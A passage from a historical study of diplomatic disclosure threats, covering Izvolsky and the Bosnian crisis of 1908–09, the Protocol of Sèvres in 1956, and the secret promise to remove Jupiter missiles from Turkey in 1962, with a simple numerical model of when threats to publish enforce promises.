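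Izvolsky had most reason to fear how Serbians and pan-Slavs would react. If published, his letter of 2 July would show Serbians that Russia, their protector, had offered Bosnia to their enemy, Austria-Hungary. It would also show pan-Slavs that he had proposed the annexation he was now denouncing.

Austria-Hungary threatened to release the record of Russia's undertakings over the previous thirty years, then began to leak it. The Tsar wrote to Franz Joseph, accusing Austria-Hungary of betraying a confidence. On Germany's advice, Vienna withheld Izvolsky's letters of 2 July and 23 September 1908. It could still publish them if Russia did not firmly and publicly accept an amendment to Article 25 of the Treaty of Berlin legalising the annexation.

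Vienna leaked the older papers, which showed that it was willing to publish, but it still had the letters of 1908 to threaten with. Those letters could end Izvolsky's career, whereas the older papers mainly embarrassed the Russian state, because previous ministers had negotiated most of them.

Publication would also have done Vienna little harm at home. It had already announced the annexation, and most of the Austrian public outside the Czech areas approved. Proof of Russian consent might have helped it abroad by making the annexation look less unilateral. Vienna's main risk was losing the Tsar's trust, which the leaks had already damaged. Germany had more reason for caution, since it was a party to the treaty of 1881.

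The two letters proved Izvolsky's consent much better than they established its terms. He wrote the first before Buchlau, so it could not show what the ministers had agreed there. In the second, he explained that the record was with the Tsar, but the letter could not replace that record. This weakness hardly reduced the threat, because a Serbian nationalist would care that Russia had offered Bosnia, and much less about whether Izvolsky had first asked for a conference. Vienna could therefore have used the letters just as effectively against a minister who had kept his word as he understood it.

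### Germany's demand and Russia's weakness

Russia accepted the annexation only after Germany added its own pressure to the threat and the leaks. Germany had told Austria-Hungary on 30 October 1908 that it would share responsibility for any decision and, if necessary, send military help. On 22 March 1909 Germany asked Russia for a clear yes or no on the amendment to Article 25, and warned that if Russia did not agree, it would withdraw from the negotiations and "let things take their course". Izvolsky advised the Russian cabinet to accept, arguing that Austria-Hungary would otherwise be free to act against Serbia. The cabinet agreed, and on 23 March the Tsar informed the German ambassador. Serbia, now isolated, recognised the annexation on 31 March.

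Most explanations of Russia's retreat start from the balance of military power. Vucetic (2021) attributes the retreat to the defeat by Japan and the revolution of 1905, which had left Russia unready for war. The American historian Bernadotte Schmitt, who published a monograph on the annexation in 1937, put more weight on the alliance between Austria-Hungary and Germany. According to Manojlovic's summary, he argued that Russia and Serbia gave way because war with Austria-Hungary would also mean war with Germany, and therefore certain defeat. Nekljudov also credits German support. These explanations are compatible, since a stronger Russia could have answered the German demand differently.

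Contemporaries disputed whether Germany had coerced Russia. In April 1909 The Spectator dismissed the denials in the continental press because they addressed only the manner of the German ultimatum, not its substance. The British ambassador in Vienna, in a dispatch printed in *Mitteilungen des Österreichischen Staatsarchivs* (1982), reported that Aehrenthal seemed to disclaim responsibility for Germany's action and to imply that Austria-Hungary would have been willing to approach the powers itself. The ambassador could not tell whether Vienna had asked for Germany's help. Aehrenthal had an interest in playing down that help, both to take credit for the success and to avoid blame for the method.

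Russia had begun to retreat before 22 March. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1909) reported on 6 March that Izvolsky had advised Serbia to drop its demands for territory and for Bosnian autonomy. A week later the magazine relayed a report from The Times that the mood in St Petersburg was depressed and that people there expected an Austrian ultimatum to Serbia. The journalist E. J. Dillon had already declared that Russia's prestige among the other Slavs had "faded into nothing". A New Zealand newspaper quoted his article on 31 March, and Roads to the Great War (2020) reprints it. Military weakness alone could explain this early retreat. Fear of publication may have hastened it, but the order of events does not show that it did.

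The threat probably mattered more to Izvolsky than to the Russian state. He had personal reasons to keep his letters hidden, and his advice carried weight in the cabinet. He could hardly tell his colleagues that he wanted to save his post, but he could openly cite the danger to Serbia, which was a sound argument. Russia could not fight, and it would have had to answer Germany even if Vienna had held no papers. The two letters would probably not have been enough to make Russia yield if it had been ready for war and Germany had stayed out.

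### Izvolsky's counter-threat

The secret came out despite Russia's acceptance. In autumn 1909 the Fortnightly Review, an English magazine, published a claim that Izvolsky had known of the annexation beforehand and approved it. In November the German weekly Die Grenzboten, in *Maßgebliches und Unmaßgebliches*, described the resulting quarrel as a duel between the two ministers in the newspapers of both countries. It said Izvolsky was so vehement because he was fighting for his post at home.

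It is unclear who supplied the Fortnightly Review with the allegation. Newspapers close to the Austro-Hungarian government repeated it, according to a cable of 12 November from St Petersburg that Auckland Star's *Russia and Austria* (1909) printed the next day. Izvolsky denied the allegation and announced that he was willing to publish all the correspondence on the European situation since an agreement of 1897, adding that this might "be inconvenient to other Powers besides Russia". The Gisborne Times' *Russia and Austria* (1909) and Dominion's *Balkan Troubles* (1909) carried the same statement, evidently from the same cable, so the three newspapers amount to a single report.

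Izvolsky's starting date suited him because it left out Reichstadt, the Budapest Convention and the treaty of 1881, which contained Russia's plainest undertakings, but included Muraviev's warning that annexation would need special scrutiny. However, a complete publication from 1897 onwards would also have included Izvolsky's own letter of 2 July 1908. He conceded in his wording that Russia would suffer too. Under the simple model, Vienna could doubt that he would carry out a threat that would hurt him so much.

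The other powers had more reason to worry. They had little stake in what two ministers had said at Buchlau, but they might not want their own dealings with Russia published, and Izvolsky was in effect inviting them to restrain Vienna. As retaliation, however, the offer came too late to affect the annexation, which Russia had recognised nearly eight months before. It would also have been a poor answer to the German demand, because publishing letters could not have protected Serbia from an army.

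Two months later, in January 1910, Aehrenthal sounded conciliatory. According to The Spectator, the Russian newspaper Novoye Vremya published a conversation in which he denied that Germany had any influence over Austro-Hungarian affairs and said that if anyone could influence the monarchy, it was Russia. He had chosen a newspaper known for its hostility to both Austria and Germany. He may have wanted to end the quarrel, but the conversation does not show that his tone was connected to Izvolsky's counter-threat.

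### The later costs

Aehrenthal received an earldom for his success. Izvolsky, whose position the threat had endangered, stayed in office until October 1910, a year and a half after Russia gave way and almost a year after the press publicised his consent. He then went to Paris as ambassador. People in the salons of the Russian capital called him "Prince of the Bosphorus", after the strait he had failed to open. His reputation suffered from both the failure of his policy and its exposure, so it is hard to say how much harm publication alone did.

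The damage to relations between the two empires lasted longer. They had cooperated in the Balkans since 1897, and Aehrenthal, as ambassador in St Petersburg, had helped negotiate their 1903 agreement at Mürzsteg, but the crisis ended that cooperation. Rauchensteiner writes that Austria did untold harm to its relations with Russia and that such humiliations feed a desire for revenge. He adds that Izvolsky had an old score to settle and was among those least inclined to moderation during the crisis of July 1914. Nekljudov thought Russia's resentment much exaggerated, since Austria-Hungary had long held real power in the provinces, and he counted closer relations with Britain as a gain from the affair. Manojlovic points out that Serbia also came out of the crisis with stronger friendships in Russia and Britain.

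The leaked papers were only one of several Russian grievances. The annexation and the German demand would have caused anger even if Vienna had kept every document secret. The Tsar's complaint to Franz Joseph is the clearest sign that disclosure did separate harm, because he was objecting to the breach of confidence. Tracing the war of 1914 to that breach would greatly overstate its effect, since two Balkan wars and an assassination came in between, and the governments concerned made many other choices.

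### Did Vienna enforce a promise?

On Aehrenthal's account, Austria-Hungary demanded roughly what Russia had promised. Izvolsky had agreed to be benevolent, to accept that Serbia would receive no land, and to say no more about Bosnia after the annexation. He broke his word by calling for a conference and supporting Serbia's claims, and Vienna used the papers to hold him to it. On Izvolsky's account, he had agreed to an annexation that the powers would approve together with changes in Russia's favour. Vienna then annexed Bosnia without waiting for that approval and used the papers to make him give up the other terms.

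The two accounts overlap. Even in his report of 4 October, Izvolsky accepted that Austria-Hungary would have the provinces and said that Russia would not fight to prevent it, so to that extent Vienna was enforcing a promise. But Vienna also demanded acceptance without a conference and without any compensation for Russia or Serbia, and neither letter could prove that Izvolsky had promised that. Here the threat looks more like a way to extract a concession. Because Buchlau produced no public treaty text for outsiders to read, Austria-Hungary, which had the more damaging papers and Germany's support, could impose its own interpretation.

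Izvolsky could not use the same method to enforce Aehrenthal's promise about the Straits. To show that Austria-Hungary owed Russia its support, he would have had to reveal what he had offered for it. Aehrenthal could reveal the bargain after getting what he wanted from it, and most of his public would applaud. A signed record might have protected Izvolsky if it had mentioned notice, a conference and the Straits. He had volunteered to write one, but Austria-Hungary could have published that too.

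## The signed protocol of Sèvres, 1956

In October 1956 Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, was about to go to war relying on a British promise he did not trust. Unlike Izvolsky, who left Buchlau with no signed record of what Aehrenthal had promised him, Ben-Gurion insisted on having the promise in writing. The resulting Protocol of Sèvres set out a secret plan for Britain, France and Israel to attack Egypt. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, tried to have every copy destroyed.

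### The plan and its danger for Israel

Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had nationalised the Suez Canal Company in July. Britain and France prepared to retake the canal by force and hoped to bring him down, but by early October they still had no acceptable excuse. On 14 October a French general, Maurice Challe, suggested to Eden that Israel attack the Egyptian army in the Sinai peninsula, so that Britain and France could then occupy the canal zone as if to separate the two sides. Shlaim (1997), in *The Protocol of Sèvres, 1956*, reconstructs the negotiations from British, French and Israeli sources. In his account, Eden disliked only inviting Israel to attack, because he did not want Britain to look like Israel's ally against an Arab country.

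The three governments settled the details between 22 and 24 October in a villa at Sèvres, outside Paris. Israel promised to launch a large-scale attack on the evening of 29 October. The next day Britain and France would call on both armies to stop fighting and withdraw ten miles from the canal. They would also ask Egypt, but not Israel, to accept a temporary occupation of key positions, a demand they expected Egypt to refuse. If Egypt had not agreed within twelve hours, they would attack it early on 31 October. Israel promised not to attack Jordan during the fighting, and Britain promised not to help Jordan if Jordan attacked Israel, although Britain was bound by treaty to defend Jordan. Another article recorded Israel's intention to occupy the western shore of the Gulf of Aqaba, which Britain and France neither supported nor opposed. All three governments promised strict secrecy.

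Israel had to attack first and then fight alone until the British joined in. Only Britain had heavy bombers near enough to destroy the Egyptian air force on the ground, and Ben-Gurion feared that Egyptian aircraft would bomb Tel Aviv before the British struck. Selwyn Lloyd, the British foreign secretary, at first expected Israel to fight alone for about 72 hours. If Britain backed out during that time, Israel would be at war with Egypt, and Britain could join other governments in condemning Israel as the aggressor.

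Ben-Gurion thought this quite possible. Earlier in October, after an Israeli raid on the Jordanian town of Kalkilya, Britain had reminded Israel of its duty to defend Jordan. On 17 October he wrote in his diary that the English seemed to be plotting to embroil Israel with Nasser while Iraq conquered Jordan. His aide Shimon Peres later recalled a warning from a well-placed source that Britain might abandon Israel at the last moment. Peres's recollection appears in *How True Is "The Crown" on the Suez Cover-Up?* (Kramer, 2018), an essay that checks a television drama against the historical record and differs from Shlaim on several points.

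The signed protocol was only one of Israel's safeguards. Bargaining cut the wait for the air attack to 36 hours. In an annex that the British did not see, France promised to station two squadrons of aircraft in Israel and send two warships. Moshe Dayan, the Israeli chief of staff, planned to begin with a paratroop drop that Egypt might mistake for a mere raid.

### Who wanted it in writing

On the afternoon of 24 October, Ben-Gurion proposed that all three sides sign a document and regard it as binding. Shlaim notes that the Israeli participants glossed over this in their memoirs, presumably to play down Ben-Gurion's part in the plot. Eden had sent Patrick Dean, a senior Foreign Office official, and Donald Logan, Lloyd's private secretary. Eden had told Dean what Britain would and would not do, but not whether to put anything in writing. By 7 p.m. a secretary had typed three copies in French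 on a portable typewriter.

Dean and Logan later said the document took them by surprise. Shlaim accepts this and describes French and Israeli officials drafting it in the kitchen. Kramer cites Israeli testimony to the contrary. Mordechai Bar-On, the secretary of the Israeli delegation, remembered Dean arguing over the wording, and Ben-Gurion recorded in his diary that two men from each side had drafted the text. Kramer's version seems more likely, because the diary is the earliest evidence and Dean and Logan had to explain themselves to an angry prime minister.

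In both versions, Dean read the text, initialled each page and signed at the end, subject to his government's approval. Christian Pineau, the French foreign minister, signed for France, and Ben-Gurion signed for Israel. Dean thought refusing would increase suspicion of Britain and Eden would want a precise account of what Israel intended. A negotiator with firmer instructions might have refused to sign, as the Kennedy administration did in 1962 over its promise to remove missiles from Turkey.

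In the American diplomatic record, an *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian gives the same signatories and timetable. It is a weak check, because it relies on participants' memoirs, and it omits Britain's promise about Jordan. It reports Lloyd's later defence that the paper was simply "a record of the discussion" and that Britain had only described how it would react to certain events. But under the protocol's last article, the arrangements would take effect once all three governments had agreed to them, and a mere record would not need such a clause.

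### Eden's attempt to destroy the copies

Eden saw the document late that night. Dean remembered that he was surprised and not very pleased, while Logan remembered that he was furious. The next morning Eden sent both men back to Paris to have it destroyed. Pineau left them in a locked reception room for hours and then refused, partly because Ben-Gurion had already taken a copy to Israel. The request had shown Eden's partners how much the document could hurt him, and Dean and Logan got the impression that the French suspected him of wanting to be free to deny or abandon the plan.

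Eden still had to confirm that Britain agreed. He wrote only to Guy Mollet, the French prime minister, promising that in the situation envisaged at Sèvres Britain would "take the action described", but not mentioning a protocol. Mollet sent a copy to Ben-Gurion, who complained in his diary that the letter could be interpreted in various ways. Yet Eden had signed the letter himself, whereas only an official had signed the protocol for Britain. Mollet's covering letter also expressly confirmed the protocol, so Israel now had better proof than it had taken home from Sèvres.

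Eden had the British copies and translations collected at 10 Downing Street, and the signed British copy has never reappeared. Edward Heath, then the government's chief whip, remembered that Norman Brook, the cabinet secretary, left a meeting with Eden that winter with orders to destroy the relevant documents. Pineau refused to show the French copy to a journalist in the 1960s, and only one page of it turned up among his papers after his death.

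The sources conflict on what happened to Israel's original copy. Shlaim writes that it was under lock and key in the Ben-Gurion Archives, and King's College London's *Copy text of the Protocol of Sevres, 24 Oct 1956* also places it there. Kramer reports that the original was lost, and that when Peres let a British film crew see the document in 1996, they found only a faded photocopy in a sealed envelope. Kramer gives more detail, but Shlaim was a consultant on the film. Even if only a photocopy survived, it was enough to settle what the three countries had agreed, because by 1996 participants from all three had described the meeting at Sèvres in print. A photocopy had not been enough for Gabon, whose opponent disputed the text.

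### What Britain did

Israeli paratroopers landed near the Mitla Pass in Sinai at about 5 p.m. on 29 October. The table compares Britain's promises with its conduct from then on.

| British promise | What Britain did |
|---|---|
| Call on both sides to stop on 30 October | Eden announced the demands that afternoon, with a twelve-hour limit |
| Attack Egypt early on 31 October | British bombers attacked at about dusk, some twelve hours late |
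| Use the means necessary to enforce the demands | Troops landed on 5 and 6 November but stopped 25 miles down the canal when Britain accepted a ceasefire |
| Not help Jordan if it attacked Israel | Jordan did not attack, so Britain never had to choose |
| Keep the arrangements secret | Eden denied them for the rest of his life |

The Israelis waited nervously for the raids at dawn on 31 October. At noon their representative in Paris cabled that the British had postponed the bombing because of Egyptian anti-aircraft fire and fighters. Bar-On instead attributes the delay to the British air commanders, who had not been consulted and thought a daylight attack too dangerous. Israel therefore fought for about 48 hours before the bombers came. The delay was Ben-Gurion's best opportunity to threaten to publish the protocol, but neither Shlaim nor Kramer records that he did.

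Britain did more for Israel than the protocol required in some ways and was openly hostile in others. On 30 October it vetoed an American resolution in the UN Security Council calling on Israel to withdraw. Two days later Eden told the House of Commons that Britain and France would make sure that Israel left Sinai, which infuriated Ben-Gurion, and on 2 November the cabinet suspended arms exports to Israel. By the ceasefire on 6 November, Israel had captured the coast it wanted and had agreed to stop fighting, so it had little reason to insist that Britain occupy the rest of the canal.

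### Silent possession and a reported threat

In their accounts of the talks and the war, Shlaim, Kramer and the State Department's historians do not describe Israel threatening to reveal the protocol if Britain failed to attack. The closest thing to such a threat is in a report to London by General Charles Keightley, the allied commander, from whom Eden had hidden the plan. At the start of November, Keightley's superiors told him to warn the French against helping Israel openly. A French liaison officer replied that the governments had agreed on certain help and that, if they did not honour the agreement, the Israelis would "publicise and exaggerate" it.

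This would be a disclosure threat if it came from Israel. But Keightley heard it secondhand from an officer whose own government wanted to keep helping, and did not report that any Israeli leader had authorised it. The bombing of Egypt had already begun by then, so the warning cannot explain Britain's decision to attack. It may have helped keep French aircraft at Israeli bases, from which they were still flying on 4 November, though France had its own reasons to leave them there.

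Israel certainly had proof of the agreement, and Eden knew it did. Without a stated threat, though, a promisor has to guess which act will lead to disclosure. The signed copy would have made a disclosure believable, but Eden still had to estimate whether Ben-Gurion would publish. Silence also suited Ben-Gurion. He needed Britain's bombers within days, would have gained nothing by insulting Eden, and could not lose face by failing to carry out a threat he had never made.

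Ben-Gurion probably would not have published the protocol if Britain had broken it. Publication could not have made Britain send its bombers. It would have embarrassed France, whose aircraft were protecting Israeli cities and whose leaders had agreed at Sèvres to supply Israel with a nuclear reactor. It would also have undermined Israel's claim that it had gone to war because Egypt was about to attack. But if Britain had deserted it, Israel would already have faced condemnation and might have wanted to share the blame.

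The protocol would also have been hard to use against Eden if he had stayed out of the war. The Arab governments and the United States objected to the attack on Egypt, and publication would have shown them that he had plotted it and then held back. They might have forgiven that more easily than plotting the attack and taking part. Conservatives who wanted Nasser gone would have been angrier about a breach. Eden probably told only a few senior ministers the details of Sèvres, so fear that Ben-Gurion would publish his copy could have influenced only a few of those who had to approve the war.

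Above all, Eden wanted to attack. Brook's handwritten cabinet notes, described in The JC's *Eden's fears about Israel in Suez war*, show that Eden worried in October that Israel would not attack, because he could hold his forces ready for only another week or two. Breaking his promise would therefore have hurt him, and he would probably have kept it without any document. The protocol could have mattered only if he had lost his nerve between 29 and 31 October, and there is no sign that he did. It did not prevent Britain from retreating a week later, under pressure on the pound and from Washington.

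### Denials and late proof

Rumours of the Sèvres meeting circulated in Paris within days, and on 1 November Pineau told the American ambassador about it, hoping to win support. Washington already suspected a joint plan, partly because of heavy radio traffic between Paris and Israel, and it withheld financial help from Britain without needing to see the protocol. Keightley (1957), in *Lessons from Suez*, concluded that a military operation will not achieve its aim unless enough of public opinion at home, in the Commonwealth and in the West supports it. Britain had lost much of that support by visibly attacking Egypt, so only part of the damage counts as a loss from exposure of the secret agreement.

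Without the document, Eden could still deny the agreement. According to The JC, one minister asked his colleagues, "What line should we take on collusion?" Another, Iain Macleod, suggested admitting that Britain had known of Israel's intentions while denying any prior agreement. When asked in Parliament on 5 December about planning "in conjunction with an Israeli attack", the defence minister replied that Keightley's visits to London had concerned military precautions (Hansard, 1956). Later that month, Eden went further than Macleod had proposed and told the Commons that "there was not foreknowledge that Israel would attack Egypt".

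The lie increased Eden's exposure loss, because the protocol would now prove that he had misled Parliament as well as plotted the war. But the fighting was over, so Israel could no longer use the threat of disclosure to make Britain attack. At most, it could have used the threat to ask for something new. Eden resigned in January 1957 with the protocol still secret, and he repeated his denials in his memoirs three years later.

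Ben-Gurion said he himself kept silent because he had given his word, although he owed Eden nothing, and because he believed the secret gave him a hold over Eden. In 1968 he told a New York Times correspondent that Eden had become friendly to Israel only after discovering that Israel had copies. As evidence, he said Eden had crossed the street to shake his hand at Winston Churchill's funeral in 1965. This evidence is weak because Eden knew about the Israeli copy before the war began, yet his government suspended arms exports to Israel a week later. By 1965 he had also been out of office for eight years. Eden did defend Israel's attack in his memoirs, but doing so also helped him defend his own policy.

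Israel also had reason to keep the protocol secret, since it would have exposed Israel's part in planning the war. Its former officials revealed the story more freely than the document. Peres was the main source for a Hebrew book on Suez in 1965, and Dayan described the terms in his 1976 memoirs, as Pineau did the same year. British readers had already learned of French aircraft and crews in Israel from articles such as The Spectator's *The French intervene* (October 1959). Ben-Gurion nevertheless told Bar-On that Israel could consider releasing the protocol only after Eden's death.

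Ben-Gurion died in 1973 and Eden in 1977, but Peres withheld the protocol until 1996, releasing it only after the British and French governments said they did not object. The protocol confirmed that Eden had lied to Parliament, but it was released forty years too late to force him from office.

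## The secret promise to remove missiles from Turkey, 1962

In October 1962 President John F. Kennedy's administration secretly promised the Soviet Union that it would remove American missiles from Turkey. The administration refused to let Moscow create a record of the promise, whereas Eden had tried to destroy the record of his at Sèvres. When the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent a letter setting out what he had been promised, the president's brother handed it back. Washington also attached a penalty to disclosure, even though it was the party that had made the promise. The United States removed the missiles the following April.

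### The offer of 27 October

The Soviet Union had secretly placed nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the United States had responded with a naval blockade. On 26 October Khrushchev implied in a letter that he would withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade the island. The next morning he also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiters, intermediate-range nuclear missiles, from Turkey. That afternoon the Americans lost a reconnaissance plane and its pilot over Cuba, and pressure on the president to attack increased.

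In his formal reply, the president accepted the terms of 26 October and did not mention Turkey. Robert Kennedy, his brother and attorney general, discussed Turkey privately that evening with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin (1962) reported in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* that Kennedy said the president was ready to agree on Turkey too and needed four to five months to withdraw the missiles, but could say nothing about it in public.

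Robert Kennedy gave the same period, four or five months, in his own memorandum of the talk (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1962). He wrote that there could be no quid pro quo and that NATO would have to decide, though he was sure the matter could be resolved in time. He also wrote that he had mentioned the period on instructions, so it was not his private guess.

The two sides' records also differ on how many people knew of the promise. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that only two or three others in Washington did. *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Burr and Nuti's two-part study of the declassified documents, puts the number at nine, including the Kennedys, Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. Vice President Lyndon Johnson was not among them. Robert Kennedy may have given a low number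 to impress on Dobrynin how sensitive the matter was. The low number also made a leak seem less likely than it was.

He explained the secrecy by pointing to NATO, whose council had approved the missile bases. He said that announcing a unilateral withdrawal would tear the alliance apart. The American ambassador in Ankara, Raymond Hare, warned the State Department the same day that the United States would lose much if the Turks thought it was trading away their interests to appease an enemy.

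The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) argues that the president was also protecting his reputation for toughness at home. He told his predecessors Dwight Eisenhower and Harry Truman that he had rejected a trade over Turkey. He also secretly edited a magazine article that accused Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the UN, of wanting "a Munich" because Stevenson had proposed such a trade. In January 1963 Rusk told a Senate subcommittee that the withdrawal had nothing to do with Cuba. Like Eden's denials, these statements increased the exposure loss.

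### The letter that came back

On 28 October Khrushchev publicly announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba, and did not mention Turkey. In a private letter the same day, *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, Khrushchev (1962) repeated the period of four to five months for removing the missiles from Turkey and said he had kept Turkey out of the public message because Kennedy wished it. But he added that his public proposals "took into account the fact that you had agreed" to resolve the issue of the Turkish bases. If Kennedy had replied without contradicting this, Moscow would have had written proof of an exchange.

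Dobrynin delivered the letter on 29 October. Robert Kennedy read it twice and said nothing. The next afternoon, after consulting Rusk and Llewellyn Thompson, an adviser on Soviet affairs, he asked Dobrynin to take the letter back. Kennedy and Dobrynin both recorded the meeting.

In *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin*, Dobrynin (1962) reported that Robert Kennedy had confirmed the understanding but refused to put it into letters, even the most confidential ones. Kennedy said that nobody could know when such letters might surface, and that this one "could cause irreparable harm to my political career". Instead, he gave his word and cited the president's earlier oral promise to Khrushchev to withdraw some American troops from Thailand, which the president had kept. He told Dobrynin that he could ask Rusk or Thompson if he had doubts.

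Robert Kennedy gave Rusk his version in the National Security Archive's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962). In this account, he called the letter misleading and repeated that there could never be a deal over the Turkish bases, and Dobrynin replied that he understood. He did not mention his career. When Dobrynin said that Moscow had never intended to publish the correspondence, Kennedy answered that Moscow had also said it never intended to put missiles in Cuba.

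Dobrynin's account is more believable on the main point. Rusk himself had suggested giving the assurance, so he did not need to be told that there was no deal, and the memorandum reads as if it was written for the files. Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, who edited Robert Kennedy's diary for publication, later said the diary was "very explicit" that the Turkish missiles were part of the deal. But Dobrynin had his own reason to stress how firm the promise was, because he had taken the letter back before receiving instructions. An editorial note to Khrushchev's letter in the American diplomatic record states that Robert Kennedy returned it because it involved a quid pro quo. The note adds that no record of the meeting had been found, but two have since come to light.

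Moscow still had its copy of the letter and Dobrynin's cables, but Washington could have dismissed these Soviet documents as inventions. Robert Kennedy warned that if the president had to answer the letter, he would write something Moscow would not like, presumably a denial that there had been a bargain. Insisting on a reply might therefore have produced a signed American document that contradicted the Soviet claim. Dobrynin also advised Moscow that refusing to take the letter back would only weaken the firm statements he had just heard.

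### When disclosure cancels the promise

In a 1988 memoir, which the National Security Archive reprints, Bundy wrote that Robert Kennedy's instructions were to make plain that any Soviet reference to the assurance would make it "null and void". Dobrynin's cables of 27, 28 and 30 October record repeated requests for secrecy but no warning in those terms. In the 28 October cable, *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to USSR MFA*, Dobrynin (1962) noted that even the president's press secretary had not heard of the agreement. Two days later he assured Robert Kennedy that Moscow regarded it as strictly secret. Even if no one stated the penalty, Soviet leaders could guess that a president embarrassed in front of NATO would find it hard to remove the missiles.

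In the simple model, Belmar warns that it will publish if Arda breaks its promise. In 1962 the warning came from Washington, which had made the promise and said it would consider itself free if Moscow published. Suppose that the removal of the missiles was worth 10 to Moscow and that revealing the bargain would bring it 6 in prestige. While the missiles are still in Turkey, Moscow would gain 6 but lose 10 by revealing the bargain, so it stays silent. Once the missiles are gone, it can reveal the bargain and gain the 6 without losing the 10.

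The condition therefore makes the assurance of silence believable while the promise is pending, without weakening a threat to publish after a breach. But it stops working once the promisor has performed, which is when the promisor has most to hide. It also rewards delay, because Moscow would stay silent as long as it still expected Washington to remove the missiles. The four-to-five-month period limited how long Washington could exploit this.

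If Moscow had wanted to threaten disclosure, the refusal of written proof would also have hurt it by making its claim more believable after compliance than after a breach. A Soviet claim that the president had traded the Jupiters away would sound plausible if they disappeared on schedule, but like an excuse from a government that had backed down if they stayed in Turkey. The model instead assumes that the audience is equally likely to believe a disclosure in either case. Suppose Arda's voters would believe a disclosure with probability 0.7 after compliance but only 0.3 after a breach. With the other figures of the starting case, the additional expected loss from a breach falls from 16 to 0.3 × 0.6 × 40 − 0.7 × 0.1 × 40 = 4.4, well below the 10 that the prime minister gains by breaking his word.

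### Taking the missiles down

The United States could not simply remove the missiles, because Italy and Turkey had signed agreements to accept them. It decided to withdraw the Jupiters from both countries, which made the Turkish withdrawal less conspicuous. It told both governments that the Jupiters were obsolete and that submarines armed with Polaris missiles would replace them.

Most of the officials who had to arrange the missiles' removal did not know the reason for it. In November 1962 the State Department's European bureau wrote a paper arguing for leaving the missiles in place or at least postponing their removal. Rusk, who knew about the promise, signed it anyway. McNamara put the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, in charge of the removal and later recalled telling him not to ask why.

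The president asked McNamara at the end of December what was being done, and McNamara proposed starting by 1 April. Seymour Weiss, a State Department official, wanted to keep any date out of the talks with the allies in case it suggested a deal. But McNamara revealed the date by telling both defence ministers that the Polaris submarines would be on station by then. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, visited Rome in January and found that almost everyone he met suspected an agreement with the Russians. Some cited the date as a clue. Rusk promptly instructed American embassies to discourage Kissinger.

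Turkey's generals were harder to persuade. According to the second part of Burr and Nuti's study (2023), the United States won them over with more military aid, early delivery of fighter-bombers and a Polaris submarine's visit to the port of Izmir. It had planned to cut military aid to Turkey to $120 million, but instead authorised up to $150 million in equipment. Dismantling began in Italy on 1 April and in Turkey on 15 April. On 25 April McNamara told the president that the last Jupiter in Turkey had come down the day before. This was four weeks after the end of the longer of the two periods Robert Kennedy had mentioned.

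### Why Washington kept its word

Fear of exposure is a poor explanation of why Kennedy kept the promise. Neither Dobrynin's cables nor Robert Kennedy's memorandum of 30 October contains a Soviet threat to publish, and Moscow had no American document to publish. Leaving the Jupiters in place would also have been a safer way to keep the secret, because removing them meant explaining a sudden change of policy to NATO, the Senate and two allied governments. Several senators, including John Stennis, did not believe the explanation.

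The missiles' age explains more of why Washington kept its promise. According to Robert Kennedy's published memoir, the president had long wanted them out and had ordered their removal before the crisis. In his memoirs, Khrushchev called the American pledge "symbolic" because the missiles were already obsolete. If so, Washington would have gained little by breaking its promise, and a weak threat of disclosure, or none, could be enough to enforce it. But obsolete missiles can stay in place for years. The Jupiters still had political value to Italy and Turkey, and General Lauris Norstad, the departing American commander in Europe, objected that removing them would weaken the West's nuclear capability.

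Polaris made the withdrawal easier to defend, but military planning did not require it in April. The deputy director of the American targeting staff told the Joint Chiefs that losing the Jupiters would leave a gap that would matter less after July 1963, when more long-range missiles entered service. Planners concerned only with targets could have waited until the summer, so the promise to Moscow better explains the hurry.

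The remaining explanation is that Washington wanted to preserve the settlement and the private channel that had produced it. By the spring of 1963 the Soviet missiles had left Cuba, so Washington already had what it had bargained for before it fulfilled its own side. But a breach might have persuaded Khrushchev that the president's word was worthless, and much else depended on that word, including the American promise not to invade Cuba. A later official memorandum, published by the State Department, calls that promise an implicit understanding that the two sides had "never formally buttoned down". Robert Kennedy had also told Dobrynin that he expected to need their private channel again.

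This explanation best fits the timing and the president's personal interest, though the evidence is indirect. Many of the American papers on the Jupiters are still classified, and the open ones contain little about the president's reasoning. The safest conclusion is that he had little to gain by breaking the promise and would have put a relationship he valued at risk.

### Why Moscow stayed silent

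Until late April 1963, Khrushchev could have lost the withdrawal by disclosing the promise. After that he could have disclosed it without this risk, and he had a reason to. The magazine article that attacked Stevenson had also quoted Rusk's remark that "the other fellow just blinked", and it became the accepted account that Khrushchev had backed down.

Khrushchev may have cared more about the opinion of his colleagues in the Soviet leadership than about that of the public. Sorensen recalled that Kennedy wanted Khrushchev to be able to tell them that the missiles would leave Turkey, which he could do without telling the newspapers. Khrushchev also wanted more private dealings with Washington. In his letter of 28 October he hoped that the agreement would help to settle other questions, and Dobrynin advised Moscow to tell Robert Kennedy that it would respect the secret and wished to continue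 the exchange. Publishing the pledge would have ended these private dealings, and the White House would have denied making it. If Khrushchev really thought the pledge was symbolic, he may also have doubted that revealing it would do much for his reputation.

Khrushchev eventually revealed the promise after he fell from power, when he had no more dealings with Washington to protect. In memoirs he recorded on tape, a volume of which was published in the West in 1974, he said plainly that Kennedy had promised to remove the missiles from Turkey and Italy in exchange for the Soviet withdrawal. (Dobrynin's cable mentions only Turkey.) İsmet İnönü, who had led Turkey's government during the crisis, told parliament in 1970 that Turkey had learned of a deal in 1963, but he did not make clear how.

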